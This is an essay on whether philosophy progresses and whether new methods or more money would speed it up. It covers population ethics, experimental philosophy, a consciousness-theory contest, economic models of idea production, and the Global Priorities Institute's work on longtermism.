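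Chalmers argues that new fields often leave the old big questions open, as psychology did with mind and body and linguistics did with meaning. Logicians and physicists have come closer to settling such questions. Even if philosophers got credit for everything that psychologists, logicians, linguists and economists have resolved since 1809, he thinks too few of that year's big questions would be settled to bring philosophy's progress close to that of the hard sciences.

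The other limit is that speciation doesn't explain why these particular questions remain unsettled. It explains why the questions we call philosophical are unsettled in general, because questions leave philosophy once people find a method for settling them. It could be luck that people found methods for some questions early and not for others, but Chalmers finds this implausible. Something about the remaining questions must make them harder for us, and speciation doesn't explain what it is.

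### Parfit's mere addition argument

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It is part of moral philosophy, where formal results rarely produce agreement, but here they came quickly. Parfit started the modern debate in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an argument about adding people. In this version, the numbers show how good each person's life is for them, and any life above zero is worth living:

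| Population | Who exists | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at 100, and 10 others at 50 | 75 | 1,500 |
| B | 20 people at 80 | 80 | 1,600 |

The extra people in A+ have lives well worth living and don't affect anyone else, so A+ doesn't seem worse than A. B has a higher average than A+, a higher total and no inequality, so B seems better than A+. If A were better than B, it would also have to be better than A+, which it doesn't seem to be. So B is not worse than A.

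The argument is stronger if the original people also become slightly better off whenever new people join them. Each addition and each levelling out then seems to be a clear improvement. Each round doubles the population and lowers average welfare by a fifth. After 20 rounds, there are about 10.5 million people with a welfare of about 1.15, which is supposed to be better than the original ten people at 100.

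Parfit called this sort of result the Repugnant Conclusion. The conclusion is that for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit hoped someone would find a theory, which he called Theory X, that avoided this conclusion without implying others just as bad.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

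In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved that no theory could satisfy a short list of conditions that Parfit seemed to want from Theory X. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius then proved a series of stronger theorems with weaker conditions, which are harder to reject. One of them, published in 2011, shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five of these conditions, which are stated loosely here:

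| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that one is better |
| General non-extreme priority | Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as giving one other person a tiny benefit |
| Non-elitism | It is acceptable to make one person slightly worse off if this brings enough worse-off people up to the same level |
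| Weak non-sadism | Some amount of suffering is so bad that adding people who suffer it is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living |
| Weak quality addition | Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones |

Familiar theories break at least one of these conditions. If only total welfare matters, enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of excellent ones, which breaks the last condition. The view that only average welfare matters breaks weak non-sadism. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 100. Adding one person in agony, at −100, lowers the average to about 98, while adding 100 people at 10 lowers it to 55. On this view, adding the person in agony is therefore better.

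Philosophers have learned a great deal from these theorems about which principles can't be held together. The theorems came only 5 to 27 years after Parfit's book, and nobody needs to keep looking for a theory that meets all five conditions on Arrhenius's terms. But the theorems don't show which condition to drop. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Others, such as Larry Temkin, deny that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first must be better than the third. In 2018 Teruji Thomas also argued that Arrhenius's strongest theorems depend on an assumption about welfare that people can reject, that a limited number of small steps leads from an excellent life down to a barely good one.

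There has been some agreement since. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement that implying the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't necessarily make a theory inadequate. This matters because many people had treated the implication as a refutation. But the signatories didn't agree on which theory is right, and they chose to sign, so they don't represent the whole field.

### Experiments on philosophical judgments

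Experimental philosophers test how people judge the cases that other philosophers argue about. In a 2003 study, Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Hardly anyone had expected moral judgments to affect whether people call something intentional. Philosophers still disagree about whether this effect is part of the concept of intention or a mistake people make when they want to blame someone.

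Some early findings turned out to be wrong. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that most East Asian students they asked thought the person in a Gettier case really knows, while most Western students disagreed. This alarmed philosophers who relied on such cases, but the study included only 23 East Asian students. Later researchers failed to reproduce the difference, and in 2017 Edouard Machery and colleagues found that most people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States agree with Gettier that the person doesn't know. Researchers using the new method therefore corrected the mistake within about 15 years, which is faster than philosophers usually settle a question by argument.

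Florian Cova and colleagues checked experimental philosophy more systematically by having teams in several countries repeat 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% of the results held up. In a similar psychology project published in 2015, only 36% of the repeated studies gave a statistically significant result. Experimental philosophy's rate is good for a young field, but the comparison is flattering. Many experimental philosophers change the wording of a story and ask what people think, and the effects of such changes tend to be larger and easier to reproduce than the subtle ones many psychologists look for.

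In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In a second study, in 2015, they also tested the effect of wording, using a case in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Philosophers, like other people, tended to choose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but to gamble when it was described as letting 400 die.

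Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to stop and think about different versions of the case before answering, but this didn't help. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected.

In the PhilPapers Survey, only the trolley questions showed a clear order effect, so order effects may be limited to certain kinds of cases. Where they occur, philosophers should put less trust in their verdicts and in theories that depend on them. Chalmers thinks experimental philosophy has mostly made people less confident in answers to the big questions without supplying better ones. That counts as progress if progress means eliminating errors, but it moves the profession away from agreement, at least at first.

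### A contest between theories of consciousness

Chalmers gives the science of consciousness as a recent example of questions moving out of philosophy. The New York Times (2025) cites a 2021 survey that counted 29 theories of consciousness, and quotes the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni, who said that researchers have no incentive to kill their own ideas. In 2018 she and others began planning an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. They called their group the Cogitate Consortium.

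They chose two theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, widely broadcasts information about it. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. The theory's supporters expect the relevant network in humans to be mainly at the back of the brain.

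Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They measured blood flow in some people's brains, magnetic fields in others', and electrical activity in a third group, epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data.

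| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | Best at the back, and the front adds nothing | At the front too | Both areas revealed whether it was a face or an object. The back also revealed which way a face was turned, but the front did so weakly at best |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted. The front had a burst at the start but not at the end |
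| Which areas are active in step? | Areas at the back, the whole time | Front and back, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory. Another measure found brief links, which fit the workspace theory better |

Both theories had some success, but each failed on something its supporters had called important. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted bursts at the start and the end. The equipment was probably not the cause, since it picked up such bursts elsewhere in the brain. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, and its absence is a problem for the theory. However, only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, where the theory's supporters expected part of that synchrony, compared with 472 at the front. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

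The contest didn't end the dispute. After the team announced early results in June 2023, 124 scholars signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports that some signatories thought the theory's core assumptions were untestable. Liad Mudrik, who helped lead the project, replied that her team had tested the theory and falsified one of its predictions. Both claims can be true, because the team tested the theory's predictions about the brain, not its mathematical core.

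Defenders of the workspace theory also objected. The preprint *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* points out that people could clearly see every picture, so the experiment couldn't test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. The objection is fair, though the theory's leading supporters had agreed to the design in advance.

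Ferrante and colleagues had warned that theorists could respond to bad results by changing their claims about the brain and keeping the core of their theory. Chalmers describes much the same problem in philosophy, where opponents can easily reject a premise. The contest made it harder to defend a theory this way, because everyone can see which predictions failed. But Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper and has a theory of his own, told The New York Times that he didn't think the challenges had affected the theories.

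The method is also slow. The project took seven years from planning to publication and tested two theories. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* argues that testing more than two dozen theories this way isn't feasible, since each project takes years and theorists can revise their views in the meantime. More tests are coming, including experiments on monkeys and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out a plan for these animal experiments in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, and supporters of both theories signed it.

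For now, few people think the field is close to an answer. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) describes it as at an impasse. Highfield's *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (2026) reports that Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, two senior figures in the field, have published a paper arguing that its grand theories haven't proved useful. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers that researchers would locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years. He conceded in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* says the Cogitate results supported his concession. Even if Koch had won, philosophers could still have asked why activity there comes with any experience at all.

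### Mapping and checking arguments

Some philosophers have tried to speed up understanding arguments, and the best evidence comes from teaching. In 2018 Simon Cullen and colleagues reported on a 12-week seminar in which students diagrammed the arguments in philosophy papers. On a test of logical reasoning from the American law school entrance exam, these students improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group, a large effect that is roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the top quarter. But the researchers didn't assign students to the groups at random, and nobody seems to have tested whether such diagrams help professional philosophers settle anything.

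Others have tried to map whole debates. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl used a language model to find 6,059 positions in 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and record whether each author argued for or against them. He then plotted the papers, placing similar ones close together. The map separated papers that accept the Chinese room argument, which tries to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding, from papers that reject it. Such a map could help newcomers get to know a debate, but it only shows which positions people hold, and Noichl presents the work as a pilot study.

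Computers have also found mistakes that people missed. In 1970 Gödel wrote a formal proof that God exists, based on axioms about "positive" properties. Philosophers discussed it for decades, mostly in a slightly different version by Dana Scott. When Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave Gödel's original axioms to an automated theorem prover, it found that they contradict one another. Scott's version is consistent, and the computer confirmed that its conclusion follows from the axioms, but no theorem prover can check whether those axioms are true.

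### How philosophers rate the methods

The 2020 survey asked philosophers which methods are the most useful or important, and let them accept or reject each one:

| Method | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis (working out what a concept involves) | 70.9% | 11.6% |
| Empirical philosophy (using results from science) | 60.0% | 14.5% |
| Formal philosophy (using logic and mathematics) | 55.5% | 12.9% |
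| Intuition-based philosophy | 49.5% | 29.0% |
| Linguistic philosophy (analysing language) | 46.2% | 21.5% |
| Conceptual engineering (improving concepts) | 39.5% | 20.6% |
| Experimental philosophy | 32.6% | 35.9% |

Conceptual analysis is the most popular method in the survey, and philosophers have practised it since Socrates. Experimental philosophy is the only method that more respondents reject than accept. This isn't strong evidence that it works badly, because people tend to value what they were trained to do, and some philosophers may resent a method that makes their judgments look unreliable. The survey also asked about usefulness rather than speed, and a useful method could still be slow.

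### Whether the methods made philosophy faster

Chalmers concludes that no new method of the last century or so has produced convergence on the big questions. His conclusion covers the methods above as well as phenomenology (the careful description of experience), feminist philosophy and cross-cultural philosophy. He thinks each has led to insights, but that philosophers disagree as much as ever. Scientific and formal results need further premises before they bear on a philosophical question, and those premises are often as controversial as the conclusion. Any method that brings convergence will have to go well beyond these.

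This seems right about the big questions. But much of what philosophers do agree on is that certain narrower views are wrong, and new methods helped show this. Chalmers once asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone in the profession accepts. Most suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views, and several depended on formal tools. Lewis couldn't have proved his result about conditionals without probability theory, and Arrhenius's theorems would have been very hard to find by exchanging examples. Not every such result needs a new method, though, since Gettier used only two short stories.

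These examples don't show that philosophy as a whole sped up. They are successes that people remember, and philosophers use formal methods most where they expect them to work. There are also many more philosophers than in 1900, so the field could produce more results each decade even if individual philosophers worked no faster.

A better test would start with questions that philosophers had stated precisely by a certain date, chosen without looking at what happened next. Researchers would record how long it took specialists to stop disputing each one, then compare areas that adopted a method with similar areas that didn't, before and after the adoption. They would also have to include the questions that are still open. Otherwise recent questions would seem to have been settled faster, because any question from 2010 that has been settled by now took less than about 16 years.

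Nobody appears to have measured whether any new method has sped philosophy up. The PhilPapers Surveys can't be used to measure this, because philosophers were already using nearly all of the new methods by the first survey in 2009, and no earlier survey shows how fast opinion moved without them.

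## Whether more money and researchers would speed philosophy up

A donor can pay for more philosophers, or for existing ones to teach less, but can't buy a new method. How much this funding speeds philosophy up depends on how much each extra researcher adds and on whether philosophers build on one another's results.

### The case for spending more

Very few people work on some of the questions that matter most. One example is how to act on tiny probabilities, which is a question in decision theory. Fewer than fifty decision theorists gave an opinion on Newcomb's problem in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Only 23% of the philosophers invited took part, so about 200 decision theorists may have been invited. A few dozen new posts would noticeably enlarge a field of that size.

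Philosophy is also cheap. The journalist Nathan Schneider, quoted in The Immanent Frame's *The philosophy of Templeton* (2012), observes that philosophers rarely need more equipment than a library card and an armchair, so grants often just buy them time. A grant that lets someone do research five days a week instead of two adds as much research time as hiring one and a half more people at two days a week, and no one new needs training. Some projects are expensive, such as the Cogitate experiments on consciousness.

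Money could also bring in people from other fields. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a hypothetical Manhattan Project on what makes a human life good. Any answer depends on facts about human nature, and no single philosopher can master all the psychology, anthropology and history involved, but a large team might. It could probably settle many factual disputes, though philosophers could accept all its findings and still disagree about whether a happy life based on a delusion is a good one.

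Early work in a neglected area may yield more than later work, because nobody has found the easy results yet. In population ethics, for example, the main impossibility theorems came soon after Parfit started the modern debate.

### Growth without agreement

Sceptics can reply that universities have already tried hiring more philosophers. In a 2026 paper for the Aristotelian Society, LSE's Lewis Ross describes long-term growth in philosophers' output, with new specialist journals and thousands of papers on narrow questions, but no convergence on the big ones. He doesn't say how many philosophers there are, but the world has at least the 7,685 invited to the 2020 survey, which left out most of those who don't publish in English.

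This record is evidence against the idea that hiring more philosophers is enough to produce agreement. But it doesn't show that the extra philosophers achieved nothing. Many of them went into new specialities, and nobody knows how divided a smaller profession would be today.

Career incentives may be part of the problem. Ross wonders whether academic philosophy rewards disagreement. It could, since journals have little reason to publish a paper that merely agrees with an earlier one. Intellectual fashions can also look like progress. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes "pseudo-disruption", in which a field with no consensus to overturn takes an academic "turn" that doesn't really break with the past. More money could then produce more of these turns rather than more progress.

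Richard Pettigrew is more positive about ordinary academic work. In Daily Nous, he defends what he calls epicyclical papers, which slightly amend a theory that fails in some case. They can be useful if somebody tracks which amendments worked, but they also take up the time of readers who might otherwise have found a better theory.

Some thinking also can't be done in parallel. A philosopher checking whether a long argument is coherent can't give half of it to a colleague, and critics can't answer a theory before someone has proposed it. If a quarter of the work on a question has to be done in sequence, adding researchers can't get it done more than four times as fast as one person working alone.

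### The economists' model of idea production

Economists often describe the discovery of ideas with this equation:

new ideas per year = α × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and α is a constant that covers everything else, such as how hard the subject is. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work.

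| λ | Effect of twice as many researchers | Effect of ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times the rate | 1.78 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.16 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |

If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast, and a hundred times as many to progress ten times as fast. A hundredfold increase is hard to imagine unless AI systems can do the work.

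On recent trends, an unusually fast-moving dispute in philosophy would take about 51 years to go from a 55–45 split to 90–10. If agreement rose in proportion to new ideas, doubling the researchers at a λ of 0.5 would cut this to about 36 years. A slower dispute would take about 134 years instead of 190. These are large reductions, but they wouldn't help anyone who needs an answer within a decade.

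The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is above 0, old ideas help, as Frege's logic helped Montague analyse English. If it is below 0, researchers find the easy ideas first and the rest are harder to find. If φ is −1, for example, doubling the stock of ideas halves the rate at which the same number of researchers find new ones. With a λ of 0.5, the field would then need four times as many researchers to keep up its old rate.

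### Why philosophy has no agreed output

Estimating λ and φ for philosophy would require counting its ideas. Economists can use computer chip density or crop yields, but philosophers don't agree on what to count. *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?* (2024) considers several measures, including Chalmers's, and argues that no objective measure is currently suitable for comparing the progress of entire fields.

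Whether more money and researchers would speed philosophy up could depend on how we measure progress. Suppose a university hires ten philosophers who publish fifty papers, refute two theories and persuade half their colleagues to give up a view that nearly everyone held. The new hires made a lot of progress if we count papers or refuted theories, but they set philosophy back if we measure agreement, even though the old consensus may have been wrong.

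Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, argues that the main obstacle to scaling philosophy up is the lack of a precise definition of it. He suggests defining philosophy as the search for concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately, as molecules and reactions did for chemistry. A funder could then measure progress by counting new fields. But new fields appear rarely, and Gettier's counterexamples and Arrhenius's theorems would score badly on this measure because neither divided a subject into separate parts.

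Ruthenis also thinks that discoveries of new concepts often depend on a few particular people, whereas several researchers tend to make the same routine discovery at about the same time. If so, philosophers duplicate each other's work less than researchers in routine science do, which is a reason to expect a higher λ. But it would also matter a great deal whom a university hired, and the equation ignores differences between researchers.

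### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence about returns to research comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* They divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Doubling the density of computer chips about every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found large falls in research productivity, meaning the growth each researcher contributes, across the industries, products and firms they examined.

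Progress can continue even as ideas get harder to find, as *Draft for comment* argues. Computer chips, for example, kept improving because companies kept hiring researchers.

The measure also shows productivity falling when researchers are finding as much as ever. Suppose a field has 100 results and adds 10 a year, so it grows by 10%. When it has 1,000 results and the same researchers still add 10 a year, it grows by only 1%, and their measured productivity has fallen by 90%. Economists have good reason to count this way because they want to explain percentage growth in incomes, but philosophy doesn't need to grow by a constant percentage. Settling ten big questions every year would be good progress even if the percentage kept falling.

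Even so, part of the result probably applies to philosophy. Philosophers, like engineers, are likely to solve the easier problems first, and many of those problems then leave philosophy as new disciplines split off. But philosophers also discover questions that nobody had asked, as Frankfurt did about free will, and some of these may be easy. So funders should expect diminishing returns in old debates, but they can't estimate the size of the decline from research on computer chips.

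### Whether large fields get stuck

A field could also slow down because its researchers publish too much. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that readers who can't keep up with new papers judge them by how they relate to famous old ones, so authors stay close to the famous work. They also argue that new ideas compete for attention, and few get enough to spread.

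Citation data fit this account. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when researchers published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when they published 100,000. Across subjects, the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed much less from year to year in large fields than in small ones.

Chu and Evans also used an index of "disruption". Roughly, a paper counts as disruptive if later authors who cite it tend not to cite the older work it drew on. The shares below are their estimates, and multiplying them by the number of papers gives the totals:

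| Papers published in the field that year | Disruptive papers | Papers in the top 5% for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49%, or 490 | 8.8%, or 88 |
| 10,000 | 27%, or 2,700 | 3.6%, or 360 |
| 100,000 | 13%, or 13,000 | 0.6%, or 600 |

The shares fall steeply, but the totals still rise. If we treat papers as the input and disruptive papers as the output, λ is about 0.7. For the most disruptive papers, λ is about 0.6 between the first two rows and only 0.2 between the last two. These estimates suggest that growth still helps, but less and less.

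They are also shaky, because Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes and the index is in dispute. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used a similar index to argue that science as a whole had become less disruptive. A team led from Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied in *Nature* in 2026 that almost the entire decline disappears once they correct for references missing from databases. A paper with no recorded references looks extremely disruptive because the index can't count later citations to the work it drew on. Such gaps are more common in older records. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reran the analysis with their critics' dataset, measure and exclusions, and still found a substantial decline. According to INSEAD, *Nature* published their reply on the same day as the criticism.

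Fields were usually smaller in the past, so missing references could also affect Chu and Evans's study, though the critics were not writing about it. The finding about the 50 most-cited papers is safer because it doesn't use the index.

In philosophy the index would be even less reliable. Philosophers cite many books, and *Is science really running out of disruption?* reports that papers citing books can look falsely disruptive because major databases leave the books out. Philosophy is also much smaller than electrical engineering, so adding a few hundred people probably wouldn't overwhelm its readers. But Chu and Evans's explanation seems plausible for philosophy, where a reader has to work through an argument to judge its quality. To avoid the problem, a funder could reward a few substantial pieces of work, as Chu and Evans recommend for science.

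### Whether findings add up

Adding researchers helps most when each can use what the others find. Scientists do this by accepting results on the testimony of competent colleagues, which philosophers are much less willing to do.

Philosophers sometimes divide a big question into smaller ones. Someone who wants to know which acts are right may ask whether only consequences matter, then which consequences, then what makes a life go well, then how to measure it. Other people write papers on each question. But if nobody accepts the answers without redoing the reasoning, they may never be combined to help answer the original question. Ross worries that philosophers are putting a lot of effort into predictably futile work.

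Ross argues that philosophers can rely more on one another's work within research programmes, groups that share many assumptions and methods. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, can accept a colleague's proof from axioms they share. Philosophers who agree that only welfare matters, and that everyone's counts equally, can rely on one another's analysis of a health programme. If such a group's approach is reliable and its answer to a big question is true, he thinks the group could know that answer even while the rest of the profession disagrees.

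Rival programmes usually can't all be right, so a given philosopher is probably working in one that is wrong. Ross offers the consolation that such work may still help later philosophers get things right.

This affects how a donor should spend money. Suppose 100 philosophers are split equally among five programmes, one of which is right, and a donor pays for 100 more. With a λ of 0.5, spreading the new philosophers evenly makes the right programme 1.41 times as fast. Putting them all into one programme makes that programme 2.45 times as fast, but a donor who picks at random has an 80% chance of choosing a wrong one, so the right programme becomes only 1.29 times as fast on average. Concentrating the money is better on average if the donor has more than about a 29% chance of picking correctly. That threshold is low, but donors may easily overestimate how well they choose.

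Splitting into camps therefore slows philosophy down, but extra researchers can still help. The more serious problem is that outsiders can't tell which camp is right. Even if one programme speeds up and finds the truth, the profession as a whole may go on disagreeing.

### What large gifts have bought

In January 2018, the investor William Miller, a former philosophy graduate student, gave $75 million to the philosophy department at Johns Hopkins University. Times Higher Education's *Johns Hopkins philosophy department receives $75 million gift* says it was believed to be the largest donation ever to a university philosophy programme. The gift was meant to expand the full-time faculty from 13 to 22 within ten years. CBS News' *Investor To Donate $75M To Johns Hopkins Philosophy Program* reports that the money would pay for nine endowed professorships, with $10 million for graduate students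 and postdoctoral researchers.

Richard Bett wrote in *Statement from the Chair of the Department of Philosophy at Johns Hopkins* (Blog of the APA, 2018) that leading departments typically have well over 20 faculty. He argued that philosophers are more likely to thrive when they have more people to talk to every day.

Hiring was slow. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Students question impact of philosophy donation* (2019), the department had made two hires after almost two years and planned seven more. In autumn 2025, Johns Hopkins was still advertising posts as part of the expansion.

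Some of the philosophers Johns Hopkins hired with the gift may also have come from jobs elsewhere. In one advertisement, *Associate or Full Professor (endowed chair)*, the university sought someone "of outstanding international reputation", who would almost certainly already have a job. Hiring that person increases the total amount of philosophical research only if their old employer replaces them or the new post gives them more time for research. Funding for graduate students and young researchers is more likely to bring new people into the field.

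The John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on what it calls the Big Questions, has paid for work on particular topics. In Florida State University's *Al Mele of Philosophy to lead $4.4 million private grant*, the philosopher Alfred Mele says he wants to "speed up our understanding" of whether people have free will, though he doesn't expect an answer in four years. He planned to pass about $3.4 million of the grant on to other researchers. Florida State University (2014) later announced another $4.5 million from Templeton for his work on self-control. The Fortnightly Review reports that Templeton gave John Martin Fischer $5 million to study immortality, and quotes the philosopher Brian Leiter calling the foundation "a windfall" for philosophers.

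Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether these gifts sped anything up. The PhilPapers Surveys show a small shift toward compatibilism about free will between 2009 and 2020, which coincided with Mele's free-will project. This is only a weak hint that the funding helped, because the shift could easily have had other causes and convergence wasn't the project's only aim.

Critics worry that money also influences conclusions. Why Evolution Is True's *Another big Templeton grant for philosophy* (2019) quotes an objection that compares Mele's work to good news about bacon from researchers paid by a bacon foundation. According to the objection, the work may be honest and excellent, but readers should remember that the funder hoped for this message. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that Mele's arguments are wrong, and philosophers can check them more easily than a laboratory's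 data. Funders probably have more influence over which questions people study than over what they conclude. Directed funding, including the money behind Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, is meant to influence the choice of questions.

### Which areas should respond best to effort

Daily Nous' *In Which Areas of Philosophy Should We Expect Faster Progress?* (2023) puts this question to philosophers, assuming progress means getting closer to true answers. It suggests that new areas might progress faster because they have more easy problems left to solve. One reader agreed and named bioethics, AI ethics and the philosophy of science and technology.

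The equation supports this if the areas are otherwise alike. With a λ of 0.5, adding ten people to an area that has ten raises its rate by 41%, while adding them to an area that has 1,000 raises it by only 0.5%. The smaller area starts from a lower rate, but it still gains about eight times as many new ideas from the extra ten people. But philosophers may have neglected the smaller area because nobody can see how to begin, in which case extra people could achieve very little.

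Kenny Easwaran replied that philosophers can also make faster progress on old questions when new evidence or techniques become available. Linguists have documented thousands of languages over the past century or so, which gave philosophers of language much better evidence about what languages have in common. He also thinks that real computer systems resembling those in famous thought experiments, such as the Chinese room, will give people better-justified intuitions about them. Another reader warned that new science can also mislead philosophers. He thought reading about evolution had pushed the British idealists, a group prominent in the late nineteenth century, in the wrong direction on socialism and political philosophy generally.

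Age isn't a reliable guide to how much work is left. A third reader pointed out that historians have studied medieval Christian thinkers far more than medieval Islamic and Jewish ones. More researchers could almost certainly make progress on the Islamic and Jewish thinkers, because there are texts to edit, translate and interpret. But this would mostly be progress in understanding what people thought, which might be less useful to a funder who wants to know what is true.

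More money and researchers would probably help most with questions that few people have studied, that can be stated precisely, and whose answers people can check without accepting a particular philosophical outlook. Population ethics met these conditions in 1984. Able people have worked on the mind–body problem for centuries, and the two sides still reject each other's premises, so a few more research posts are unlikely to change much. The moral status of AI systems is harder for a funder to judge. The subject is young, so there may be easy distinctions and arguments left to find, but much of it depends on what consciousness is, one of the oldest disputes in philosophy.

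## The Global Priorities Institute as a test of directed philosophy

From 2018 to 2025, donors funded the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research centre at Oxford, to get philosophers and economists working on questions that universities had neglected. The institute's *History of GPI* describes these as unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good from an impartial point of view. GPI also encouraged academics elsewhere to work on these questions. It is one of the clearest cases of donors trying to speed up philosophy on chosen questions, though nobody designed it as an experiment.

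### Money and questions

The University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens* lists three founding donors. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave over £2 million. The financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million, which secured posts for Hilary Greaves (the first director), William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. The investor Shamil Chandaria committed another £1 million.

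Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* puts the first grant at £2,410,953 over five years, including a supplement from August 2019. Five more followed, and the six grants on Open Philanthropy's list add up to about $17.6 million. These are the purposes that Open Philanthropy gave for them:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 | Three early-career fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars |
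| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | More early-career fellows |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | General support over four years |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | General support over two years |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operating costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Operating costs |

The total is less than a quarter of William Miller's gift to the Johns Hopkins philosophy department. By late 2021, the Global Priorities Institute had 15 full-time researchers.

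*A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) centres on what to do with limited resources if the aim is to do the most good. Greaves and colleagues chose longtermism as the institute's main focus because they found it plausible, neglected, and likely to have radical implications if correct. By the end of 2019, every researcher at the institute was working on at least one project centrally related to longtermism.

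The agenda makes the institute easier to assess, because it set out questions before anyone knew which ones would yield results.

### The case for longtermism

Greaves and colleagues define longtermism as the view that some of our actions are better than others mainly because of their effects on the very long-term future. The argument for it assumes that both direct and indirect effects count, and that a benefit matters equally whenever it occurs. Since far more people may live in the future than are alive now, even a small improvement in humanity's prospects could outweigh all of an action's other effects.

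Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foundation has $100 million to spend. A malaria charity that saves one life for every $5,000 would save 20,000 people with it. A programme against pandemics would instead lower the chance of human extinction this century by one in a billion. If another 100 trillion people will live if humanity survives the century, the programme is worth 100,000 lives on average, five times as many as the charity would save.

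In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, first released in 2019, Greaves and MacAskill argue that in a wide range of decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the very long-run future. They also claim that people ought to choose this option, and that the conclusion doesn't depend on accepting consequentialism.

### Objections from inside the institute

David Thorstad, who joined as a postdoctoral researcher in autumn 2020, became one of the most persistent critics of this case. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he points out that people who survive one dangerous century may die out in the next. His simplest model gives every century the same probability of extinction, r, and the same value, v, if humanity survives it. Then:

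expected value of the future = v × (1 − r) / r

gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk = f × v

The second formula doesn't contain r, so even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, however large the risk was. If r is one in six, humanity can expect to survive about five more centuries. With 10 billion people in each century, the pandemic programme above is worth only about 60 lives on average, far fewer than the malaria charity saves.

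Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay constant. Many of them think humanity is in a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it gets through the next century or so. In the example, the programme beats the charity if there is at least a 20% chance that the risk will fall far enough for the 100 trillion people to exist. Thorstad doubts there are good reasons to expect such a fall. His model shows that the case for longtermism depends on a prediction about risk over many centuries, which nobody knows how to check, but it doesn't refute longtermism.

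In *The scope of longtermism*, a 2021 Global Priorities Institute working paper, Thorstad argues that longtermism applies to fewer decisions than its supporters suggest. Options with large and predictable effects on the far future may be rare, and the person deciding may not be aware of those that exist.

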